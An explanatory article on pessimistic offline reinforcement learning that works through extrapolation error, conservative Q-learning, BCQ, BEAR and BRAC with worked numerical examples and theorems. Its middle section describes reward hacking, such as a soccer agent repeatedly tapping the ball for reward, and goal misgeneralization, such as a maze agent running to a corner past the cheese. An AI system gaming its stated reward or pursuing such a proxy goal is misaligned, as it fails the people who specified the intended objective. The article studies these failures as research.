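# Pessimistic value learning in offline reinforcement learning: does it protect against a wrong goal?

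## Learning from recorded data, and two ways it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards how to make a series of decisions. The program usually learns by acting, observing the results and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call "batch" reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed dataset of past experience and does not interact with its environment during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medical treatment as an example. Letting a half-trained program experiment on patients would be unsafe, but treatment histories already show what physicians did and how the patients fared.

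A program that learns from recorded data can misjudge where an action leads, or it can end up pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers developed most offline methods to deal with the first problem. These methods share a principle of pessimism, which many papers call conservatism. It covers any rule that makes learning treat actions poorly covered by the data as worse than their estimated value. It is much less clear whether such a rule helps with a wrong goal, and the answer depends on exactly what the program computes.

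### States, actions, rewards and values

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some *state* and the program chooses an *action*. The environment then returns a *reward*, a single number, and moves to a next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives the program an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state.

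The program's objective is to maximize the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later, and about 0.35 ten steps later.

Most of the methods at issue here learn a *Q-function*. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Anyone who knew the Q-function of the best possible policy could act perfectly by looking up the available actions and taking the one with the highest value. That optimal Q-function satisfies an equation due to Richard Bellman, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes in essentially this form, averaging over the possible next states s′:

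Q(s, a) = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

In words, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows.

*Q-learning* turns the equation into a procedure. It takes one recorded *transition*, which consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It computes the right-hand side of the equation from the current estimates and moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards the result, called the *target*. This update is a *Bellman backup*, because it carries value from a later state back to an earlier one. Repeated backups spread information about a distant reward to all the steps that lead to it. The target itself contains an estimate, so each update corrects one estimate using another.

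The Q-function can be a table when there are only a handful of states, but with images or robot joint angles it has to be a neural network. The network outputs a value for any state and action, including ones absent from its training data. When actions are continuous, as in robotics, the learner usually cannot compute the maximum over actions exactly. Actor-critic methods then train a second network, the actor, to propose actions to which the Q-network (the critic) assigns high values, and use these in place of the exact maximizing actions.

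### Why a fixed dataset causes trouble

An offline learner has only a list of transitions to learn from. The *behavior policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced them; in the hospital example, it is the physicians' policy. The *data support* is the set of states and actions that occur in the dataset with positive probability. An *out-of-distribution action* is one that the dataset rarely or never contains in a given state.

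In principle, Q-learning can use anyone's experience, because the backup does not depend on who chose the action. The difficulty is that the backup takes a maximum over every action available in the next state, including those that nobody ever took there.

Suppose a state, the junction, offers three actions, A, B and C, each truly worth 1. The dataset contains A and B many times and C never. After some training, the estimates are 0.8 for A, 1.1 for B and 2.0 for C. The errors for A and B are sampling noise, which more data would shrink. The network has no evidence about C, but the maximum over the three actions uses its estimate of 2.0 because it is the highest.

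Suppose three recorded steps lead to the junction, each with a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. The last step before the junction gets the target 0 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8, although its true value is 0.9. The step before that gets 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, and the first step gets 0.9 × 1.62 ≈ 1.46. The last column gives the result if the maximum at the junction includes only the recorded actions, A and B.

| Steps before the junction | True value | Maximum over all actions | Maximum over recorded actions |
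|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0.80 |

Every value in the third column is twice the true value. The error comes from one unrecorded action, which makes the values of well-recorded actions wrong too. The steps before the junction are all recorded, perhaps thousands of times, and more copies would only fix the estimates more firmly at the wrong numbers.

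The example is mild because it contains only one bad estimate, and the discount shrinks the resulting error in states farther away. If in every state the estimate for some unrecorded action were 0.1 above that of the best recorded one, each backup would pass on nine tenths of the existing error and add another 0.1. The overestimate would grow from 0.1 to 0.19 to 0.27 and level off at 1.0, ten times the original error. The example is also mild because C is as good as the alternatives, so choosing it does no harm. If C were truly worth −5, a policy that follows the highest estimate would still choose it.

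Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem *extrapolation error*, meaning the error in a learned value for a state and action that the data do not cover. They trace it to three sources. The data may be absent, as for action C. The data may be too sparse to show how chance affects outcomes, so that a risky action recorded once, with a lucky result, looks safe. Training also weights each transition by how often it occurs in the dataset, which makes the network least accurate on the rare actions that a new policy may come to prefer. They also prove that when the Q-function is a table, Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a different environment, in which each unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value in the table. In that setting, the value of 2.0 for action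 C would never change.

Extrapolation errors need not be too high on average. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that maximization turns errors in both directions into a lasting overestimate, because it selects values that are too high and ignores those that are too low. In online learning this can even help, because the program explores by trying the overrated action and then corrects its estimate from the result. In offline learning the program can't try the action, so the estimate goes uncorrected.

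To show the effect, they trained a standard actor-critic algorithm, DDPG, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using three kinds of dataset. One came from an agent that explored with a lot of random noise, and another held a million transitions from an already competent agent. In the third and most informative test, two agents using the same algorithm learned at the same time from the same transitions, but only one chose the actions. The other did markedly worse in every trial. In all three settings, the agent learning from another agent's data had value estimates that were unstable or diverged upwards, and on the competent agent's data it soon began choosing actions that agent would not have taken. Levine and colleagues reproduce a related result, from earlier work by Kumar and others, for another algorithm on a simulated running robot. The return first rises with training and then falls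 sharply, and adding more data does not generally prevent the fall, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting.

This diagnosis is still standard several years later. *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving policies from offline to online training, treats value estimation errors as the main problem that offline methods try to overcome. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) gives the same explanation, that errors enter a backup and then spread.

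The remedies differ in where they apply pessimism. Conservative Q-learning lowers the learned values of actions that are rare in the data (a *value penalty*). Batch-constrained, behavior-regularized and implicit Q-learning keep the policy, or the actions used in the backup, close to the dataset (a *behavior constraint*).

### What the learner knows about rewards

All of these methods are *model-free*. In Murphy's description, a model-based learner first estimates the probabilities of the next states and the reward function, then works out a policy from those estimates. A model-free learner learns values or a policy directly from the transitions, without estimating either. Some model-based methods estimate only the next states and take the reward function as given.

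For these methods, a reward is a number stored with a transition, called the *reward label*. It may come from a sensor, a rule that an engineer wrote, a person who scored the outcome, or another program, and the learner has no access to that process. The backup adds the label, r, to the discounted value of the next state, and the Q-function is trained only on the sum. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learned value of 1.8 could mean an immediate reward of 1.8 with nothing to follow, or a reward of 0 followed by a state worth 2.0, and the Q-function does not record which.

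A model-based learner that estimates the reward function could lower that estimate for states and actions where the evidence is weak. A model-free learner has no separate reward estimate, so it can only lower its estimate of total reward.

### Wrong values, wrong labels, wrong goals

According to Levine and colleagues, the reward function defines *what* an agent should do, and the algorithm determines *how* to do it. A wrong value for an unrecorded action is a fault in the "how". In the hospital example, suppose the records cover doses of a drug between one and three units, and patients who received more did better. A network fitted to those records may extend the trend and give ten units the highest value, though no patient ever received ten. The labels are accurate records of how patients fared, and the goal, healthier patients, is the intended one, but the program's estimate of what ten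 units would do is wrong.

A wrong reward label is a stored reward that does not express what the designers want. Murphy mentions a soccer-playing agent that gets a reward for each contact with the ball, to encourage it to learn the game. It may learn to touch the ball, let go and touch it again, and never try to win. If the same reward labels a set of recorded matches, a program could estimate every value perfectly, for actions that occur thousands of times, and still end up tapping the ball on the spot, because the labels reward doing so. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent does well by the stated reward and badly by the true one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a formal definition from 2022, under which a pair of reward functions is hackable if some policy is strictly better than another under the stated reward but strictly worse under the true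 one.

The remaining fault can occur even when every label is right. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a mouse that searches mazes for cheese and gets a reward only for the cheese. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" therefore require the same moves in almost all of them, and the program may learn either goal. "Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*, an objective that agrees with the intended one on the training data and differs from it elsewhere. If the cheese is in the middle of a new maze, a mouse with the proxy goal runs skilfully past it to an empty corner. Shah, Varma and others at DeepMind, and Langosco and others before them, call this *goal misgeneralization*. Its best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in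 which the coin was always at the end of the level during training.

Correct labels give little protection here. Suppose that returns are scaled so that the best possible score in a maze is 1 and the worst is 0, and that the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in a thousand. A policy that always heads for the corner then falls short of the best average score by at most 0.001. Training that stops within 0.001 of the optimum, as real training may well do, can't rule out this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of mazes that separate the two goals is no larger than the margin of error in training, some policy that counts as near-optimal in training pursues the proxy when the environment changes. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and whether training finds it depends on the network and on chance. Their setting is a learner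 that interacts with its mazes, but the same arithmetic applies to a dataset whose recorded mazes have the same proportions.

Talk of a program's "goal" can suggest more than the evidence supports. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) require only that the behavior in a given setting amounts to performing some task well, and they make no claim about inner representations or desires. Here, the *learned goal* is the objective that best describes what a trained policy pursues in situations where the candidate objectives would lead to different behavior. The paper also distinguishes a wrong goal from a lost ability. In one of its cases, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill. When they replaced the expert with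 a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it around the obstacles, collecting negative rewards and scoring worse than an agent that did nothing.

The word "proxy" causes some confusion because writers on reward hacking use it for the stated reward, where the flawed objective is in the labels. In the maze, the flawed objective appears only in the trained policy, not in the dataset.

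A wrong value and a wrong goal can also be hard to tell apart. If a Q-network rates "towards the corner" highly in a maze where the corner is empty, that rating is an error about something the data do not cover, much like the one about ten units of the drug. But the two errors take effect at different times. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) observes that the backup evaluates the Q-function on unrecorded actions but never on unrecorded states, which the policy meets only when it runs after training. The overrated dose distorts training because the backup uses the maximum value over actions. The mouse's preference for corners can be present in the network without affecting any backup, and it becomes visible only when the cheese is moved.

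Researchers designed pessimism to guard against overestimated values, like that of the overrated dose. Does it also protect against a wrong goal, as with the reward for touching the ball or the mouse that runs to the corner?

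## Lowering the values of rare actions: conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, keeps the Bellman backup and adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty lowers the learned value of actions that a policy based on the current values would choose more often than they appear in the data, and raises the value of actions that appear often in the data. Kumar and colleagues added it to standard algorithms with only about 20 lines of code. CQL is still a common starting point. *ANCHOR* (2026), for example, builds on it to move an offline agent into online training.

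### The loss, term by term

A network learns by reducing a number called the *loss*. In ordinary Q-learning the loss is the *Bellman error*, the squared difference between Q(s, a) and its target, averaged over the recorded transitions. CQL also needs two sets of action probabilities. The behavior policy, β(a|s), is the share of the records in state s that contain action a. The other distribution, μ(a|s), should cover the actions whose values may be too high. If B(s, a) is the target, the loss is

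½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − B(s, a))²] + α · (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)])

Each E is an average over the states in the dataset. E_data and E_β use the recorded actions, and E_μ uses actions drawn from μ.

Training minimizes the loss, so the term E_μ[Q] pushes down the values of actions that are likely under μ, and the term −E_β[Q] pushes up the values of recorded actions. An action that is equally likely under μ and β gets no net push. The factor α sets the strength of the penalty, and α = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. The Bellman error, which Levine and colleagues describe as an anchor, holds the values of well-recorded actions near their targets, so the penalty mostly moves the values of actions that the data hardly cover.

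The loss uses only states from the dataset, so the penalty has no direct effect on values in new states, such as a maze where the cheese is in a new place.

The choice of μ is still open. The actions that most need lowering are the ones with the highest current values, since the backup or the actor will pick those. Kumar and colleagues therefore let μ be the distribution that makes E_μ[Q] as large as possible, with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly μ spreads over the actions. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Substituting it into the loss gives the version that most implementations use:

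½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − B(s, a))²] + α · E_data[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a)]

The sum runs over all possible actions, and the last Q(s, a) is the value of the recorded action. The log-sum-exp smoothly approximates the maximum. For two actions with values 1 and 10 it is 10.0001, and for values 1.0 and 1.5 it is 1.97. The penalty is therefore roughly the highest estimated action value in a state minus the value of the recorded action.

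At each training step, the program computes targets for some recorded transitions and adjusts the Q-network to reduce the loss. With continuous actions, it also updates the actor, again with a bonus for variety. The program cannot sum over infinitely many actions, so Kumar and colleagues estimate the log-sum-exp in each state from ten uniformly random actions and ten drawn from the current policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes sampling from a broad mixture to choose which actions' values to lower.

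The penalty strength α is either constant or adjusted during training. To have it adjusted, the user sets a threshold τ for the gap between the log-sum-exp and the average recorded value. Training raises α while the gap is above τ and lowers it towards zero once the gap is below. With τ = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and the learned values fell as low as minus one million. With τ = 10, on datasets of human demonstrations, the values sometimes diverged upwards past one million, which is the failure CQL is meant to prevent. Kumar and colleagues chose τ by looking at the predicted values on the dataset, without running any policy in the environment.

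### One state, two actions

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see in a single state with a separate table entry for each action. For fixed μ, the loss in that state is

½ · Σₐ β(a)(Q(a) − B(a))² + α · Σₐ (μ(a) − β(a)) Q(a)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each Q(a) is zero:

β(a)(Q(a) − B(a)) + α(μ(a) − β(a)) = 0

Dividing by β(a) and rearranging gives

Q(a) = B(a) − α(μ(a)/β(a) − 1)

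The correction depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose that the behavior policy took one action in 80% of the records and another in 20%, that the rare action has the higher target, and that α is 0.2.

| | Common action | Rare action |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior policy β | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Distribution μ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Target B | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| μ/β − 1 | −0.625 | 2.5 |
| Correction, −α(μ/β − 1) | +0.125 | −0.5 |
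| Learned value Q | 1.125 | 1.0 |

The penalty makes the policy take the common action instead of the rare one once α exceeds 0.16.

Suppose the target of 1.5 was an error passed back from a later action whose value was overestimated, and the rare action is really worth 0.5. CQL then earns 1.0, where ordinary Q-learning would earn 0.5. It also reduces the error passed back to earlier states, because the highest value here is 1.125 instead of 1.5. Now suppose the target of 1.5 was correct. CQL still takes the common action, and earns 0.5 less than ordinary Q-learning would. The formula has the same inputs in both cases, so no choice of α can give the gain in the first case and avoid the loss in the second.

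The table holds μ fixed, but in the log-sum-exp version μ depends on the learned values. As the rare action's value falls, so does its share of μ, which weakens the penalty on it. Solving the equations with the same β, B and α gives about 1.08 for the common action and 1.18 for the rare one, so the learned values still favor the rare action. The preference flips only when α exceeds about 0.27.

The formula also divides by β(a), so it does not cover an action with no records, like action C at the junction. Such an action has no Bellman error to counteract the penalty, which in a table would push its value down without limit. For their proofs, Kumar and colleagues assume that every action has some probability in the data, and they note that one can always clip values to a range set by the largest possible reward.

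The correction also depends on the share of records an action has, not the number. The rare action loses 0.5 whether its 20% amounts to two records or two thousand, although two thousand would give a far more accurate estimate of its value. Kumar and colleagues describe a modified update that divides by the count, so the correction approaches zero as records accumulate.

### What the theorems prove

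The main guarantee, Theorem 3.2, concerns the expected value of a policy π. Let V(s) be its true value in state s, and let V̂(s) be its value according to CQL when μ = π. If the targets contain no sampling error, then

V̂(s) = V(s) − α · [(I − γP)⁻¹ D](s), where D(s) = Σₐ π(a|s)(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

P holds the probabilities of moving from state to state under π, and the factor (I − γP)⁻¹ adds up D over all the states the policy visits afterwards, with later ones discounted. D can be rewritten as Σₐ (π(a|s) − β(a|s))²/β(a|s), which is never negative and is zero only when π and β agree. This is the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of distance between distributions, as Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*. CQL therefore never overestimates the policy's value, and underestimates it more the further the policy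 strays from the data. In the example, D is 1.5625, and the expected value under μ drops by 0.2 × 1.5625, from 1.35 to about 1.04.

With a finite dataset, the bound gains a positive term for sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. The penalty has to outweigh this term, so α must exceed a threshold that falls as the data grow. Kumar and colleagues' settings for Atari games follow this pattern, with α = 1 when training on 10% of a dataset and α = 4 when training on 1%. The threshold contains a factor of 1/D, and D is zero in any state where the policy exactly matches the behavior policy, so no finite α is enough there.

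The bound does not hold for every action. In the example, the common action has a target of 1.0 and a learned value of 1.125. Kumar and colleagues note that any action less likely under μ than under β gets a positive correction, so its value can end up too high. *UNIQ* (2026), a paper on adapting pessimism to the coverage of the data, describes the CQL bound as holding for each recorded state and action, which the original proof contradicts. Dropping the push-up term −E_β[Q] would give a lower bound for every action (Theorem 3.1). In the table, this would subtract a further α from every value, giving 0.925 and 0.8. Kumar and colleagues kept the term because it gives a tighter bound on the expected value, which is all that policy learning uses. They also prove that β is the only distribution for the push-up term that guarantees a lower bound for every policy.

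In actual training, the policy changes along with the Q-function. Theorem 3.3 extends the lower bound to this case if the policy changes slowly enough, which is why the paper's implementation sets the actor's learning rate to a tenth of the critic's.

Theorem 3.4 is about the difference between actions, and so bears more directly on which one the policy picks. With Q for the values from ordinary backups and Q̂ for those from CQL, a large enough α ensures that

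E_β[Q̂] − E_μ[Q̂] > E_β[Q] − E_μ[Q]

CQL increases the difference between the average value of the data's actions and the average value of the actions μ favors. In the example, this difference goes from −0.25 to +0.0625. The average under β stays at 1.1, so the whole change comes from lowering the average under μ. The theorem compares only averages, so an unrecorded action may still have a higher value than a recorded one.

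Theorem 3.5 describes the policy that results. Let M̂ be the *empirical* decision process, the one in which outcomes occur exactly as often as in the dataset, and let J(π, M̂) be the return of π there. Choosing the policy with the highest CQL value is the same as solving

maximize over π: J(π, M̂) − (α/(1 − γ)) · E[D(s)]

with the average taken over the states that π visits in M̂. So although CQL adjusts values and never constrains the policy directly, it has the effect of a behavior constraint. The policy can depart from the recorded behavior if the recorded return improves by enough to pay for the distance.

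Theorem 3.6 compares this policy, π*, with the behavior policy in the real environment M. With high probability,

J(π*, M) ≥ J(β, M) − ζ

where ζ is a sampling-error term minus the improvement that π* achieves in M̂. By Theorem 3.5, that improvement is at least α/(1 − γ) times the average of D. If it is larger than the sampling error, ζ is negative and π* is better than the policy that produced the data. The sampling-error term is

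2 · (C_r/(1 − γ) + γ · R_max · C_T/(1 − γ)²) · E[√(|A|/n(s)) · √(D(s) + 1)]

Here n(s) is the number of records in state s, |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and C_r and C_T measure the noise in rewards and transitions. The error grows when states have few records and when the policy moves away from the data. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so the numerical guarantee is weak for long tasks unless the dataset is very large.

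These proofs treat the Q-function as a table. Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to linear functions and, under a simplifying approximation, to neural networks trained one small gradient step at a time, but leave a full analysis of deep networks to future work. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves a high-probability guarantee for one form of CQL with general function classes. It assumes that the class contains the optimal Q-function and that backing up any function in the class gives a result the learner can also represent.

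### A penalty with no reward in it

The proof of Theorem 3.5 works by rewriting the penalty as a change to the reward. CQL values a policy as if each recorded reward r(s, a) were

r(s, a) − α(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

The term CQL adds consists of action probabilities and the constant α, and does not depend on whether the reward r is right. In the soccer records from the previous section, every touch of the ball is rewarded. If tapping the ball on the spot is the common action in some state, CQL *raises* its value, by 0.125 with the numbers in the table. If tapping is rare, CQL lowers its value by 0.5, which may be enough to make the policy prefer another action. This protection comes entirely from the action's rarity, and CQL would lower the value of an equally rare, correctly rewarded action by the same amount.

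Rewards do influence the penalty indirectly, through μ. In the log-sum-exp version, μ puts most weight on the actions with the highest learned values, and those values come from the labels, so a wrong label that raises an action's value also increases its penalty. This effect is limited because μ(a) cannot exceed 1. In a single update, the rare action in the example can lose at most 0.2 × (1/0.2 − 1) = 0.8, however large its reward. If both targets were ten times larger, 10 and 15, the rare action would still come out more than four points ahead. A value of α that suits one scale of rewards may therefore be far too small for another, and a large enough false reward on a recorded action will outweigh the penalty.

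### Looser penalties

Most later work has focused on the problem in the example, where CQL rejects a good but rare action. The new methods change where the penalty applies or how strong it is, but they still train on the recorded rewards unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues worry about datasets that mix many poor trajectories with a few excellent ones, where the best actions are rare. They multiply the push-up term by 1 + δ(s), where δ(s) is the smaller of the χ² divergence in that state and a tolerance set by the user. This leaves a lower bound that is closer to the true value. In the two-action example, a tolerance of 0.5 raises both learned values by 0.1, to 1.225 and 1.1, so the policy still takes the common action in this state. The increase matters for earlier decisions, when the policy compares actions that lead to this state with actions that lead to others. Zhang and colleagues also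 group similar transitions and train more often on the small groups, to give rare good behavior more weight.

Other variants lower values more selectively. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces the downward push with a constructed target value for actions that may be out of distribution, so their values settle near a definite number. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) lowers values only for actions far from the data, because a network can probably interpolate the values of actions close to recorded ones. In the drug example, if the records contain doses of 2 and 3 units, it would allow a dose of 2.5 but still penalize a dose of ten. This method relies on the network interpolating well, which is most doubtful where outcomes change abruptly between neighboring actions.

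Work from 2025 and 2026 questions using one α for all states. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) trains a small network to set a separate coefficient for each state. The coefficient falls when the policy already gives the recorded actions enough probability, and rises when it does not. *UNIQ* bases the strength of pessimism on how well the data cover each state. It cites a theoretical result by Bai and others that the ideal amount of pessimism is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records of an action. By that rule, an action with 100 records needs ten times as much pessimism as one with 10,000, whereas standard CQL treats them alike if their shares are equal.

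*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) keeps the penalty but changes the target. The new target follows the recorded trajectory for several steps (five in the experiments) instead of one. At each step it mixes two estimates of what comes next, giving weight λ to the continuation in the data and 1 − λ to the value of the policy's own action. The values then converge to those of a mixed policy that follows the behavior policy with probability λ. Less of each target depends on actions the data do not cover, so a smaller α is enough. In tests on a simulated walking robot, the method was also much less sensitive to α than CQL.

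Kim and Oh prove that the mixed policy does at least as well as the behavior policy, and present this as a guarantee that earlier conservative methods lacked. But their main statement leaves out sampling error, and with λ = 0 it reduces to an inequality that Kumar and colleagues had already derived while proving Theorem 3.6. Their bound on the distance from the *optimal* policy adds more. One term grows with λ and with the difference between the optimal and the behavior policy, while the other shrinks with λ but can become very large when the learned policy strays from the data. A large λ therefore helps if the recorded behavior was good. Kim and Oh acknowledge that on low-quality data their method can do worse than single-step targets, because it follows poor trajectories for longer.

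## Staying near the data: batch-constrained, behavior-regularized and implicit Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of rare actions. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), the behavior-regularized methods and implicit Q-learning (IQL) instead limit which actions the policy may choose or the backup may use. They all use the recorded actions as a reference, but differ in how closely the learned policy must follow them.

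### Picking the best of the plausible actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed BCQ in the same paper that named extrapolation error. When states and actions fit in a table, BCQ changes only the target of Q-learning. The maximum covers just the actions that the dataset contains in the next state:

r + γ · max over recorded a′ of Q(s′, a′)

At the junction, this rule picks B (1.1) over A (0.8) and ignores C. It needs at least one recorded action in every next state, which a dataset of complete episodes provides.

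A robot with continuous joint angles almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so most states have a single recorded action, and the rule would amount to copying it. BCQ therefore trains a *generative model*, a network that produces new examples resembling its training data. Given a state, it outputs actions like those the dataset contains in similar states. Fujimoto and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress a recorded action into a short random code and rebuild the action from it. Decoding new random codes then produces new, plausible actions. The training uses states and actions but no rewards.

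To choose an action in state s, BCQ goes through three steps:

1. It draws n candidate actions from the generative model.
2. A second network shifts each candidate by at most Φ in either direction, so as to raise its Q-value.
3. The policy takes the shifted candidate with the highest Q-value.

The backup follows the same steps to choose an action in the next state. Suppose the candidates for a drug dose are 1.2, 2.1 and 2.9 units and Φ is 0.1. The method can choose a dose of at most 3.0 units, even if the Q-network gives ten units the highest value.

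Both settings affect how far the policy can move from the data. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ takes the one action the generative model produces, which is close to *behavior cloning*, the supervised imitation of recorded actions without using rewards. With a very large n and a Φ that covers the full action range, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. Between these extremes, n determines how rare an action can be and still have a good chance of appearing among the candidates. An action that makes up 1% of the generative model's output appears among ten candidates about 10% of the time and among a hundred about 63% of the time.

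BCQ has a second, smaller source of pessimism. It trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower of their two estimates. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, estimates of 1.0 and 2.0 give 1.25 instead of the average, 1.5. Fujimoto and colleagues include this step to steer the policy away from unfamiliar states, where the estimates vary most. This weighting gives little protection against a wrong reward label that the dataset repeats many times, because both networks fit the same labels and tend to agree.

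When the actions are a short list, as in Atari games, most of this machinery is unnecessary. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, train a network G to predict the probability of each action in the data. The policy then takes the action with the highest Q-value among those that satisfy

G(a|s) / max over â of G(â|s) > t

The same restriction applies to the maximum in the backup. With t = 0, the method is ordinary Q-learning, and as t approaches 1, only the most common action is left. Because the threshold is relative, a rare action can pass if all the others are rare too. For example, if a hundred actions each make up 1% of the records, each has a ratio of 1.

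### Matching probabilities or staying within the support

A policy can stay near the data in two ways. It can take each action about as often as the behavior policy did, or it can stay within the behavior policy's support, taking any mixture of the actions that policy sometimes took. The first requirement is much stricter. Suppose ten actions each make up 10% of the records in some state, with enough data to show which is best. A policy that always takes the best one stays within the support, but its probabilities are far from the recorded ones.

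Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, use a near-uniform behavior policy like this to argue against BCQ, which they consider too close to imitation. They prefer to exclude only actions whose probability under the behavior policy falls below a threshold. Their analysis separates the error from allowing more policies, which brings in actions with unreliable values, from the error of allowing fewer, which may exclude the best policy. They illustrate this with a small grid where the task is to reach the bottom-left corner, but the recorded behavior mostly leads to the bottom-right, with a little random exploration. Unrestricted backups spread large errors from the rarely visited cells. Backups that follow the recorded behavior exactly avoid most of these errors but learn the value of going to the wrong corner. A well-chosen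 set of allowed policies does better than either.

Their algorithm, BEAR, has to approximate this idea, because with continuous actions the behavior policy's probabilities are unknown. It trains an actor to solve

maximize over π: E_data[E_π[min over j of Q_j(s, a)]], subject to E_data[MMD(β(·|s), π(·|s))] ≤ ε

The Q_j are several Q-networks, β is the behavior policy, and ε is 0.05 in the experiments. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares two sets of sampled actions using a function that scores how similar two actions are. Its square is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the sets. If the policy's actions fall among the recorded ones, the between-set average is high and the MMD is low.

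The exact MMD, with the similarity functions that BEAR uses, is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it does not really measure support. Kumar and colleagues rely on a coarse estimate from a handful of sampled actions, which mostly reflects whether the policy's actions fall in the same region as the recorded ones. In line with this, BEAR did slightly better with four samples per state than with ten.

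BEAR enforces its constraint by multiplying the MMD by a weight that it raises whenever the MMD is above ε. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that with the recommended ε the weight kept rising throughout training, which implies that the policy almost never satisfied the constraint. In practice, BEAR was applying a large penalty on distance. Replacing the adaptive weight with a constant gave modestly but consistently better results.

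Wu and colleagues built a general framework, BRAC (behavior regularized actor critic), that includes BEAR and BCQ as special cases. It subtracts a penalty α · D, where D can be any measure of the distance between the policy and the behavior policy. The actor's objective is

maximize over π: E_data[E_π[Q(s, a)] − α · D(π(·|s), β(·|s))]

The version called *policy regularization* applies the penalty only here. The *value penalty* version also subtracts it in the target for the Q-function:

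r + γ · (Q(s′, a′) − α · D(π(·|s′), β(·|s′)))

The second version, the value penalty, also affects earlier decisions. A standard choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(a|s)/β(a|s)) over the policy's actions. If the policy always takes an action that makes up 20% of the records in state s′, D there is log 5, about 1.61. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the value penalty lowers the target for the step leading to s′ by about 0.29, while policy regularization leaves that target unchanged. The lower target discourages the policy from entering states where it would have to depart from the data.

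The value penalty is closely related to conservative Q-learning (CQL). When the penalty is added up over all future states, the learned value equals the true value minus α times the discounted sum of D. If D is the χ² divergence, this is the formula in CQL's main theorem. BRAC usually has to estimate the behavior policy by cloning it, whereas CQL gets the same effect directly from recorded actions.

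A KL penalty also has a simple solution in the tabular case. For given Q-values, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to β(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α). The next table shows the probability that this policy takes the rare action in the state from the previous section, where one action makes up 80% of the records and has a value of 1.0, and the other makes up 20% and has a value of 1.5. In the last column, both values are ten times larger, as they would be if every reward label were ten times larger.

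| Rule | Values 1.0 and 1.5 | Values 10 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, α = 1 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| KL penalty, α = 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Discrete BCQ, t = 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Discrete BCQ, t = 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The rare action's ratio in discrete BCQ is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so it passes the lower threshold and fails the higher one, regardless of the size of its reward. Under a divergence penalty, a large enough reward outweighs any fixed α, as it does in CQL. A hard threshold therefore protects better against a very large false reward on a rare action, but it gives no protection once the action is common enough to pass.

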